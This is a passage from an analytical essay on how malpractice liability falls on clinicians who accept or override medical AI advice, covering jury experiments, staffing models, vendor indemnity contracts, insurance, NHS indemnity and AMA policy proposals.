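All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. But a doctor who rejected standard advice also gave a non-standard dose, so that comparison combines the effect of disagreeing with the AI and the effect of the dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the AI's influence better. Among US adults, a non-standard dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 against its advice, while a standard dose scored 5.45 with its support and 5.03 against its advice.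 Agreeing with the AI therefore raised the score by about 0.4 points for either dose. For a non-standard dose, the AI's support raised the score by about 0.8 points among German doctors but made almost no difference among the German public.

The finding that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice are equally reasonable is weaker than it sounds, because the statistical test treated gaps of up to half a standard deviation, roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points, as equivalent. That is as large as the penalty for rejecting standard advice. The data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.4 points for accepting non-standard advice among US adults, but the advantage could be nearly 0.7 points among German doctors, so a German clinician who refuses such advice may still face a penalty.

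A lower rating also doesn't mean that a doctor would lose in court. Every average in the table is above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on average found even the lowest-rated decision more reasonable than not. Bernstein and colleagues asked for something closer to a verdict, which may partly explain why their results look more threatening. The two studies also deal with different mistakes. A radiologist who dismisses a real bleed gets a fact wrong, while an oncologist who chooses another dose makes a judgement about treatment.

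Invented cases leave out much of what happens in a lawsuit. Participants read a short description, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, and many claims settle before trial. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the treatment had caused the harm, which is often the hardest part for a patient to prove. They tested one cancer scenario and kept only 57% of participants after excluding those who did not finish or failed attention checks. The German doctors came from four academic hospitals and may lack the forensic experience of court-appointed experts. Neither study included English judges, who decide clinical negligence cases after hearing expert evidence.

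### Deciding whether to override

The experiments suggest that an override is most legally dangerous when it rejects both the AI's advice and standard care. The radiologist with the chest X-ray may have done this, if the usual response to such a shadow is a CT scan. Rejecting AI advice that departs from guidelines looks safer, because the clinician can point to ordinary practice. Before overriding, a clinician can therefore ask what care they would have had to give this patient without the AI. If that care includes a scan, they need a good reason to omit it.

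Accepting every AI recommendation can still expose clinicians to blame and lawsuits. Half of Bernstein's participants blamed the radiologist even though the AI had also missed the bleed, and accepting a dangerous drug dose can cause the injury that leads to a lawsuit. Both studies also start from a patient who has already been harmed, so they measure how people assign blame, not which decisions make harm less likely. A radiologist who ordered a CT scan for every AI flag might avoid some lawsuits, but would expose many healthy patients to radiation, worry them, and use scanner time that other patients need.

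A short written reason is the best protection for a justified override. A court can learn from "Shadow unchanged since the 2021 film" what the radiologist looked at and why the risk seemed low, but it can learn almost nothing from "AI reviewed". The reason has to be true and written at the time of the decision, so the time allowed for overrides should include writing it.

The hospital has to preserve the rest of the evidence, which means keeping the original output, the version of the tool and its local error rates, including the share of flags that turned out to be wrong. A radiologist cannot show a court how often the tool raised false alarms if nobody measured it, or reconstruct what appeared on the screen if an update has replaced the software. Those records may also be evidence against the hospital, for instance if they show that managers knew radiologists had too little time to look.

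## Comparing who gains from faster work with who carries the legal risk

When AI lets a clinician finish more cases, the employer benefits immediately through more income, shorter waiting lists or a smaller payroll. The clinician signs off every extra case, and any of them can lead to a lawsuit years later. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may become liability sinks, people who absorb legal responsibility for a system's failures without having had real control over them.

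### From the moral crumple zone to the liability sink

The idea goes back to *Moral Crumple Zones* by Elish (2019), who also studied the nurses' work at Duke. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of a highly automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

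One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident mainly as human error. Another example is the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their flying time monitoring automation. The plane crashed within four and a half minutes. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

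Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and says that the article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Its medical counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Blame fell on the manufacturer's software instead of the technicians. Elish points out that investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. A radiologist who reviews AI output is easier to blame, because the image is on the screen and the radiologist could, in principle, have seen the error.

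Lawton and colleagues apply the argument to medicine and the law. In their example, an AI recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept or replace the recommendation, but may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If the patient is harmed, the clinician is still the easiest person to sue, because a software defect is so hard to prove. The employer may end up paying, but it is vicariously liable only if the clinician is found negligent.

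Being at fault can harm clinicians even when someone else pays the compensation. Those involved in a harmful error sometimes develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake can help them cope, but they can learn little from an AI error that nobody can explain. This argument draws on law and psychology and includes no data on claims. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

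*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a case that fits the argument, a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

Others doubt that the clinician carries the legal risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the US industry group Coalition for Health AI, says responsibility when something goes wrong currently falls on "the health system", according to Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. In Britain, the doctors' defence organisation Medical Protection has adopted the term "liability sink" in a call for law reform. Phillips (2026) replies in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that negligence law is flexible enough to fit the facts of each case.

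Both replies are partly right. Hospitals and their insurers often do pay, and a court can take into account that a clinician could not have known about a hidden flaw. But a heavy workload does not usually excuse substandard care. The term therefore fits a reviewer with 30 seconds per case much better than one with ten minutes, the full record and the authority to override, even though a patient could sue either.

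Even a narrow choice can make people feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI let them choose from one, two, four or six actions, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. People with only one action felt less responsible than the rest, but those with two and those with six did not differ significantly. The participants were not clinicians and no one was at risk, but the result suggests that a reviewer who can only accept or override may feel fully responsible for an error they had little chance of catching.

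Lawton and colleagues would prefer to redesign the software. The AI could predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin, and the clinician and patient could discuss these predictions. The clinician would still be liable, but for a decision they had understood and made themselves. This discussion takes longer than accepting a recommendation, so the employer would have to give up some of the time the AI saves.

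### How throughput changes a clinician's exposure

Whether faster work adds to a clinician's legal risk depends on how much it also reduces errors. Let n be the number of cases a clinician reviews in a year, m the number of harmful errors missed per case, c the chance that a missed error leads to a claim, and s the share of those claims that the clinician bears. The expected number of claims against the clinician is:

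$$E = n \times m \times c \times s$$

If AI halves m while throughput triples, and c and s stay the same, E rises by half, because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Suppose three radiologists each read 10,000 films and miss one harmful error a year. One in 50 missed errors leads to a claim, and the radiologist bears all the liability. The hospital then buys an AI that halves the number of missed errors per film and lets one radiologist do the work of three.

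| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 3 | 1 |
| Films per radiologist | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful errors missed in the department | 3 | 1.5 |
| Expected claims in the department | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Expected claims per radiologist | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Patients are safer and the hospital saves two salaries, but the remaining radiologist is more likely to face a claim. The inputs are invented, though the starting risk is realistic. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 1.8% of US physicians had been sued in the previous year (Hardiman, 2026, *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians*).

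The tripling is much less realistic. The time that AI drafts saved at Northwestern Medicine would allow a radiologist to read 18% more films at most. With that increase and half as many errors per film, the radiologist's exposure would fall by 41%. Exposure rises only if the number of cases grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, and measured gains in speed have so far been modest. A hospital that plans to triple each reviewer's caseload can expect the problem shown in the table, but one that adds a few cases a day may not have it.

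The calculation is most sensitive to m, which depends on both the reviewer and the AI. If the AI makes half as many errors but hurried reviewers miss two thirds of them instead of one third, m does not change, and an 18% increase in throughput raises exposure by 18%. A claim can also become more likely when the clinician has dismissed an AI flag. Contracts and insurance can reduce s, but that does not by itself make patients safer.

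### A model of how the liability share affects care

So far, the employer has set only the workload. Xiao, whose figures the staffing calculation used, models an online consultation platform that also sets its physicians' share of the liability. The platform first chooses the number of physicians, N, and the share of the loss from each error that they bear, θ. The physicians then choose between a fast mode, where they confirm the AI's suggestion (five minutes, 10% errors), and a slow mode, where they make their own diagnosis (ten minutes, 5% errors).

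Each error costs 2,000 dollars. Xiao also puts a price on the physician's effort, 50 for the fast mode and 110 for the slow one. A physician's expected cost is therefore 50 + 200θ in the fast mode and 110 + 100θ in the slow one. The two are equal when:

$$\theta=\frac{110-50}{2{,}000\times(0.95-0.90)}=\frac{60}{2{,}000\times 0.05}=0.60$$

Physicians work fast unless the share is above 0.60, because below that level the extra effort of working slowly outweighs the reduction in their liability.

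At 50 patients an hour, the fast mode produces five errors an hour, or 10,000 dollars in losses, of which the platform bears 10,000(1 − θ). Shifting liability to physicians also costs the platform money, because it requires legal and administrative work and makes physicians harder to keep. Xiao sets this compliance cost at 2,500θ² per physician. With five physicians, the platform's θ-dependent cost is 10,000(1 − θ) + 12,500θ², which is lowest at θ = 10,000/25,000 = 0.40.

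At that share, a platform with five physicians pays 6,000 an hour for errors, 2,000 for compliance, 1,000 for staff and 1,090 for patients' time, or 10,090 in all. Four physicians could not keep up with the arrivals, and six would raise the total to about 10,270. To make physicians work slowly, the platform would have to set their share just above 0.60 and employ at least nine of them. This would cost about 14,600 an hour, more than half of it for compliance. The platform therefore chooses five physicians, a share of 0.40 and the fast mode.

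The physicians together bear expected losses of 4,000 an hour, but their share is too low to change how they work. The liability therefore moves money from them to the platform without preventing any errors. The physicians could in theory choose to work slowly, but the platform has staffed too few of them for that, since five physicians in the slow mode can finish only 30 of the 50 cases that arrive each hour.

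This also casts doubt on Xiao's conclusion that liability and staffing are substitute safety mechanisms. Extra physicians who stay in the fast mode shorten the queue but make just as many errors per case. In this model, safer care needs both a higher liability share, which favours careful work, and enough staff to make careful work possible.

### What changes when the model counts every loss

Xiao chose all the parameters, rather than measuring them, so that each mode would be optimal in some circumstances and the best liability share would fall between the extremes. The threshold of 0.60 is therefore not an estimate of the share at which real doctors become careful. If an error cost 4,000 instead of 2,000, the threshold would drop to 0.30.

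Some of the values are also implausible in combination. Five physicians who share 4,000 an hour in expected losses bear 800 each, while the platform spends only 200 an hour to employ each of them. Nobody would take that job without insurance or much higher pay. The compliance cost is supposed to cover the difficulty of keeping staff, but at 400 an hour per physician it would offset only half the loss.

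More fundamentally, the platform's 10,090 omits the 4,000 that falls on physicians. Who pays for an error does not matter to society as a whole, so the next table counts all losses, leaves out the cost of shifting liability, and uses the cheapest number of physicians for each mode.

| Dollars per hour | Fast mode, 6 physicians | Slow mode, 11 physicians |
|---|---|---|
| All losses from errors | 10,000 | 5,000 |
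| Patients' time | 737 | 1,390 |
| Staff | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Total | 11,937 | 8,590 |

The slow mode now costs over a quarter less, even with almost twice as many physicians. Xiao also finds that the best outcome for society costs about 8,500, but compares it with the platform's own cost of 10,090 and reports a gap of about 1,600. When both are measured the same way, the platform's five physicians in the fast mode cost 12,090, so the gap is 3,500.

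The paper's claim that AI-assisted work saves 46% is also inconsistent with Xiao's formula. The claim is based on a cost of 18,700 for a platform without AI, but the formula gives about 12,400, which reduces the saving to 18%.

The slow mode's advantage is less secure if physicians' effort counts as a cost to society. Effort costs 50 per case in the fast mode and 110 in the slow one. This adds 2,500 an hour to the cost of the fast mode and 5,500 to that of the slow one, and the difference between them shrinks to about 350.

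Xiao subtracts liability per case from pay per hour and does not specify whether effort is per case or per hour. If effort is per case, the threshold of 0.60 is correct. If it is per hour, liability must be too. A constantly busy physician handles either 12 fast cases an hour, with expected losses of 2,400, or six slow ones, with expected losses of 600, so the threshold would be 60/1,800, or about 0.03. A share of 0.40 would then be far more than enough to make physicians work slowly, and the platform would also prefer the slow mode, at about 8,400 an hour with ten or eleven physicians and a liability share of about a tenth.

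All of these results also depend on the assumption that fast, AI-assisted work is less accurate than slow, independent diagnosis. If the two accuracy figures were swapped, the fast mode would be quicker, easier and safer, and physicians would choose it at any liability share. Counting all losses, it would cost about 6,900 an hour, against 13,600 for the slow mode. If independent diagnosis is 95% accurate, the fast mode costs less overall once its accuracy exceeds about 93%, because it needs fewer staff.

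Evidence from practice does not show which assumption is right. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial did better with AI support, but they were not just confirming its output. In the study by Biro and colleagues, most doctors missed the errors in AI drafts. A deployer would therefore have to measure accuracy at the speed it intends to demand. If careful review is worth the money, the model suggests hiring the extra reviewers first, since a larger liability share cannot make up for missing staff.

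### Reading the scan before the AI

Clinicians can gain some legal protection through the order in which they work. Bernstein and colleagues published a second jury experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the hypothetical case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug, which makes the bleeding worse and causes irreversible brain damage.

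*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment in which 282 people were randomly assigned to one of two versions of a case. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's flag, or twice, first without the AI and then with the flag. After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33) is unlikely to be due to chance.

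In the earlier experiment, just over 56% had sided with the patient when the radiologist used no AI. Reading the scan twice therefore seems to remove most of the penalty for contradicting a correct AI, although comparing separate experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within one. The radiologist in the second version both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the flag. No group read about a radiologist who did only one of these, so it is unclear which one impressed the participants. The experiment also did not test a case in which the AI missed the bleed too.

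The double reading made the radiologist look more careful, but the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the experiment could not show whether a second reading prevents such injuries. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the finding and notes that doctors may not have time for the second look. If an employer requires two readings but allows time for one, the log will record two hurried readings, and the patient's lawyer can use the log against the radiologist and the hospital.

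Radiologists who lack time for a proper second look may protect themselves by ordering more tests. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, study co-author Grayson Baird says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. Patients can therefore bear some of the burden of the legal risk that fast review creates for clinicians, by undergoing unnecessary tests.

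### When people blame the hospital

Employers have legal and reputational reasons to want real review. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments about harmed patients. In the first, 299 participants, nearly all in the UK, read about care by an AI alone, a physician alone, or both together. They held the hospital most responsible when the AI had acted alone (average rating 5.80), less when a physician had worked with it (5.10), and least when a physician had worked alone (4.67). Their stated likelihood of complaining or taking legal action followed the same order.

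The second experiment, with 602 participants, compared three kinds of collaboration between the physician and the AI, which the researchers called autonomous, sequential and interactive. Only the interactive kind has the physician closely involved. A summary by Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science describes it as active and meaningful collaboration, as opposed to simply relying on the AI. The average ratings of the hospital were as follows, with higher numbers meaning a stronger reaction against it:

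| Who provided the care | Responsibility | Likelihood of a complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

When the physician's involvement was slight, the hospital fared about as badly as when there was no physician at all, so a cursory signature on an AI's decision is unlikely to protect the hospital's reputation. Close involvement reduced blame and complaints to about the level for a physician working alone. The evidence on legal action is weaker, since the difference between interactive collaboration and AI alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

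The result complicates the liability sink argument but does not refute it. All three ratings concern the hospital, so the experiments cannot show whether people shifted blame from the physician to the hospital or blamed both. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Ticking a survey box about legal action is also easier than taking it, since a real patient has to find a lawyer and prove negligence.

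### The missing evidence from real claims

Mock jury studies are weak evidence of how often clinicians will face claims or lose them. Hardiman cites figures showing that 65% of US claims closed between 2016 and 2018 were dropped, dismissed or withdrawn. Only 6% reached a trial verdict, and defendants won 89% of those. Bernstein's participants, by contrast, sided with the patient more than half the time in both versions of the case. The gap between the two versions is therefore more informative than either percentage. How lawyers expect a jury to decide may still influence the many claims that settle.

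In Hardiman's survey, 38.2% of radiologists had been sued at some point in their career, mostly before today's AI tools existed. This gives a baseline, but the survey does not separate physicians who use AI from those who do not, or record how many cases each one handles or how much a claim costs. The Doctors Company's *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising* reports that the average of the 50 largest malpractice verdicts rose from $32.6 million in 2022 to $50 million in 2025. Claims often take years to resolve, according to the same insurer, so many cases over tools hospitals adopted recently have yet to appear in the figures.

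The best data for testing the exposure calculation is probably in Candello, a claims database that covers about a third of US malpractice cases, both open and closed, according to its parent, the insurer CRICO. An analysis by Candello (2025) identified more than 12,000 cases related to diagnosis, but its purpose was to find where AI might prevent harm. Testing the calculation would require searching instead for claims in which a clinician had reviewed an AI output and the patient was still harmed.

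Such a study is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the yearly risk of a lawsuit from 1.8% to 2.7%, the 50% increase used in the calculation above, researchers would need to follow about 4,300 physicians with AI and 4,300 without it for a year. CRICO alone insures 17,500 physicians. It would be harder to link each claim to hospital records of which tool the clinician used, what it recommended, how many cases the clinician reviewed that day and how long the check took. The study would also have to record who paid, because a count of lawsuits against physicians cannot show how much of the cost their employers paid.

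## Dividing liability through contracts, insurance and policy

A hospital can largely settle who will pay for an AI-related injury before any patient is hurt. It does this mainly through indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover another's legal losses. An indemnity can come from a vendor's contract, an insurance policy or a state scheme. Any such arrangement should make the party that controls a risk bear its cost, and still give the clinician a reason to check the AI's output. With a chest X-ray tool, the developer controls how many cancers the software misses. The hospital chooses the tool and sets the time allowed for review, and the radiologist decides how carefully to use that time.

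### Vendor contracts

Contracts matter because patients find it hard to win against developers in court. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, inside and outside medicine. Plaintiffs struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect. A patient who cannot identify one will try to recover everything from the hospital and its doctors, so the hospital needs a contractual right to get some of the money back from the developer.

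Mello and Guha suggest that the developer pay for errors in the tool's output and the hospital for poor deployment or misuse. Vendors tend to accept less liability than this. Minnesota Lawyer's *AI vendor contracts shift risk to businesses, lawyers warn* (2025), which covers business contracts in general, describes vendors who disclaim all liability for damage caused by relying on the output. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* reports that health care vendors typically try to exclude outputs from the indemnity, especially if the provider has modified the model, and may cover only "authorized" or "intended" uses.

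A compromise clause might require the vendor to cover the hospital's losses from errors in the AI's output, up to the fees the hospital paid in the previous 12 months, provided that a qualified clinician independently reviewed the output. The hospital would cover losses from misuse, faulty installation and inadequate review.

Suppose the AI clears a chest X-ray that shows a cancer, the radiologist agrees, and the hospital settles the patient's claim for $1 million. An arbitrator attributes 60% of the loss to the AI's error and 40% to hurried review. The hospital pays $120,000 a year for the tool. With these invented figures, the cost falls as follows:

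| Contract terms | Vendor pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor disclaims liability for outputs | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Compromise clause, capped at a year's fees | $120,000 | $880,000 |
| Same clause, capped at $2 million | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Compromise clause, but no independent review | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The compromise clause appears to make the vendor responsible for its own errors, but the cap limits the vendor's payment to 12% of the claim. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* recommends matching liability caps to the clinical risk instead of using standard software terms.

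The condition in the last row makes the hospital's indemnity depend on its staffing. If the log records that radiologists spent 20 seconds on each film, the vendor can argue that nobody independently reviewed the output and refuse to pay. A hospital that saves money on reviewers may therefore lose its indemnity. The condition is fair to the extent that the vendor priced the tool for supervised use and does not control the hospital's workload. But the hospital can ask for a narrower condition, under which inadequate review reduces the vendor's payment only to the extent that it contributed to the injury.

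An indemnity is also worth no more than the vendor can pay. A single software fault can harm patients in many places, and NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide presentation on a malpractice insurance site, lists this among its reasons for concern. If 20 hospitals each had a $600,000 claim against a vendor with $5 million of insurance and few other assets, the claims would total $12 million, but the vendor could pay each hospital only about $250,000. Mello and Guha recommend that contracts specify minimum insurance, and a hospital should also ask whether the vendor's other customers draw on the same limit.

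To use the indemnity, the hospital has to show that the output was wrong and why. Developers often hold the logs and performance data needed to show this, as the health lawyer Alaap Shah points out in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*. The firm's checklist therefore includes access to performance data, notice when performance declines, and customer approval of significant changes to the algorithm.

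These contracts can affect patients' claims even though patients do not sign them. In Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems (2023), the Alabama case in which a licence protected the developer, screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". The physicians followed the software, and the patient died weeks later. According to Mello and Guha, the developer also benefited because state law did not count it as a healthcare provider. The claim against the physicians could go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the output or reached the right answer themselves. A hospital's lawyers should read a sentence that leaves the final decision to the clinician as a liability term, even if it sounds like a safety measure. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello advises hospitals to negotiate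 around disclaimers that shift liability to users.

Whether a hospital can get better terms depends on its bargaining power. Mello and Guha described a buyer's market in 2024, with many developers competing for hospital contracts and access to patient data. A large health system can take advantage of that competition, but a small practice probably cannot. Healio (2024) reports a warning to practices that the AI company will likely supply the contract, and advice to "push back hard" for an indemnity against output errors. Hospitals can also bargain with data access. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends restricting the vendor's use of patient data to train or improve its models, so a hospital that gives up those restrictions for a better indemnity should count that as a concession.

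Mello and Guha also offer a way to decide which contracts to negotiate hardest. They estimate a tool's legal risk from the likelihood of errors, the chance that someone will catch them, the harm if nobody does, and the chance that an injured patient will win compensation. The chance of catching an error depends partly on how much time reviewers have, so the legal assessment should include the staffing plan. But legal risk is a poor guide to safety. Mello points out that a bad, opaque model may lead to fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because it is harder to prove that the opaque model caused the harm.

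Dividing liability by cause passes the test if the cap is high enough, because the developer then pays for its model's errors and the hospital pays for its own understaffing. This division protects the radiologist only if the contract covers clinicians. That coverage matters most for radiologists in independent practices, who cannot assume that the hospital's indemnity extends to them.

### Malpractice insurance

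Insurers have published little about how their 2026 malpractice policies treat AI, so a deployer has to ask its own insurer. An ordinary policy covers negligence in a clinician's professional services. This normally includes a missed cancer, whether or not the radiologist used AI, unless the policy contains an exclusion.

Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim* reports that insurers regard AI as a tool and consider a clinician who signs off on its mistake liable for it. They also require notes explaining why the clinician agreed or disagreed with the software. The article doesn't establish what any particular policy excludes or costs. Insurers may not yet have much basis for pricing AI risk separately, since NSO's presentation found little evidence of software-related claims.

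Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Those policies cover risks such as a visitor's fall and usually leave malpractice to other insurance, so the change does not mean doctors have lost cover. It is still a good reason to read the next renewal closely and to get the insurer's written answer on whether each tool is covered, including for any use outside the developer's stated purpose.

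A vendor contract can leave a hospital with losses that its insurance does not cover. Many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder took on only by contract, so if the hospital promises to cover the vendor's legal losses, its insurer may refuse to pay them. The contract may also stop the insurer from recovering money from the vendor after paying a patient. The hospital should therefore show its insurer the draft contract before signing.

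Many American doctors have "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A radiologist who approves an AI-cleared film in 2026, leaves the job in 2027 and is sued in 2028 needs additional cover for past work. An employer that keeps the income from the extra films should also pay for that cover.

Premiums typically depend on specialty, location and claims history. If a hospital increases each radiologist's caseload by 18%, the most that Northwestern's time savings would allow, the premium may not change for years, even though each radiologist is signing more films that could lead to a claim. The hospital earns more immediately but pays for the added risk much later, if at all. An insurer could correct this by asking how long reviewers spend on each case and how many seeded errors they catch, then charging hospitals more for unsafe review before anyone is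 injured.

Doctors with malpractice insurance still have their own reasons to check an AI's output. In the US, an insurer that pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named doctor must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals consult when deciding whether to let a doctor practise there. Insured doctors also lose time to lawsuits.

### State indemnity in England

NHS Resolution's indemnity schemes cover negligence in the full range of NHS clinical services, including care involving AI, according to its guidance. They also cover staff who use AI in unapproved ways or outside governance processes, provided they are caring for NHS patients in the course of their employment. If a hospital doctor asks an unapproved chatbot about a dose and follows its bad advice, the patient's negligence claim should still fall within the scheme. In research and pilot projects,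 the schemes also cover the treatment of private patients if the income goes to the hospital rather than the clinician.

The exclusion is narrow. If a wilful departure from processes amounts to actual or alleged gross negligence, the schemes will not pay for the clinician's defence against criminal charges, but the guidance does not say that the patient would lose compensation. The NHS indemnity also does not pay for a doctor's defence before the General Medical Council, the professional regulator, which is one reason doctors join organisations such as Medical Protection.

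Covering unapproved AI use protects patients, who cannot know whether their doctor followed the hospital's AI policy. It weakens one deterrent, because a doctor who ignores the policy does not have to pay the damages. But the employer can still discipline the doctor, and it is better placed than the patient to control which tools staff can open on its computers.

NHS trusts fund the state indemnity scheme for hospitals through contributions that partly reflect their claims, so a trust that reviews AI output unsafely should eventually bear some of the cost. The developer pays nothing unless the trust can recover the money from it. NHS Resolution therefore tells organisations to require manufacturers to hold adequate indemnity cover and to set out clearly in the contract how money would be recovered. It warns that a trust that agrees to carry the risk itself could take on additional liability.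 State indemnity protects the clinician well, but the trust still needs a good contract with the vendor.

### Written protection for clinicians who override

Insurance pays for a claim but does not stop a manager from punishing a clinician who disagrees with the AI. The hospital needs an internal policy to prevent that. The policy could allow clinicians to reject an AI output without discipline or loss of pay if they have examined the relevant information and recorded an honest clinical reason. The hospital would also defend and indemnify them against any resulting claim. The protection would not cover anyone who never looked at the case, falsified the record or acted outside their competence.

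The promise must cover overrides that turn out to be wrong, since few clinicians need protection for those that turn out right. In the chest X-ray case, it would protect a radiologist who dismissed the flag after comparing the shadow with an older film, even though the shadow was cancer. It would not protect a radiologist who dismissed 50 flags in ten minutes without opening the images. The hospital could still review the first radiologist's mistake and offer training, but it should treat the case like any other diagnostic error.

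The policy should also protect careful acceptance. If it protects only overrides, an unsure reviewer has a reason to reject the output for legal safety, which could mean withholding a treatment the patient needs. NHS Resolution recommends documenting the reasons for both following and overriding AI recommendations, but spending ten seconds on this for each of the 400 outputs in the staffing example would take 67 minutes a shift. A hospital could log routine acceptances automatically and ask reviewers for a written sentence only for overrides and high-risk acceptances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* similarly recommends a brief rationale for overrides and checking in proportion to the risk.

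An indemnity is incomplete if the employer can later recover the money from the employee. In Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage (1957), the House of Lords held that an employee whose negligence had injured a colleague was liable to reimburse the employer. British employers and insurers rarely use this right, but a written policy can rule it out.

An internal policy cannot bind the patient, a court or a licensing board, and it protects independent contractors only if the hospital puts the promise in their contracts. Clinicians should help to write the policy, and most would probably want to, since 85% of physicians in the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 survey wanted their employers to consult or directly involve them in decisions about adopting AI. It is unclear whether such a policy makes reviewers more willing to reject bad advice, but a hospital could test this by comparing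 the number of seeded errors they catch before and after it takes effect.

### What the doctors' organisations propose

The AMA, the largest US doctors' organisation, wants legislators to divide liability for clinical AI, which individual contracts often fail to do. In its 2026 survey, physicians ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians cannot be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports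 that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

The principle fits the test well, and the AMA's separate framework for AI agents also ties accountability to authority, control and knowledge of the risks, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Deciding which duties belong to whom is difficult. Becker's Hospital Review publishes a similar three-way division from the Pillay Framework. Developers would be responsible for design, data, performance claims and known limitations, clinicians for appropriate use, checking and documentation, and health systems for purchasing, local testing, governance, cybersecurity, workflow and training. The health systems' list does not mention staffing, so a hospital could do everything on it and still give radiologists 20 seconds a film. A law or contract built on this model should also make the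 hospital responsible for providing enough time to review.

On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective product injures a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the physician. AI companies would also have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular tool would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

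Making an organisation liable for a tool it requires is the strongest part of this policy, because the organisation chose the tool and the doctor could not refuse it. But the law would need a realistic definition of "required", because a hospital might call a tool optional and then set a throughput target that nobody can meet without it.

The protection for declining AI advice could be reasonable or far too broad, depending on how legislators draft it. Doctors have a legitimate grievance, and Medical Protection describes the same one in Britain, where they risk a negligence claim whether they reject good advice or follow bad advice. A law could provide that disagreeing with an AI is not negligent in itself, while still requiring ordinary care. That would give the radiologist with the older film a better defence, but would not help one who ignored the flag without looking. Complete immunity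 would protect both, and would remove one of the second radiologist's reasons to look.

The AMA also wants to protect physicians who used a tool as intended. If the intended use includes an independent check, only physicians who checked would benefit. If it only means following the vendor's instructions, physicians could be protected whether they accepted or rejected the AI's output, and malpractice law would give them little incentive to review either decision properly.

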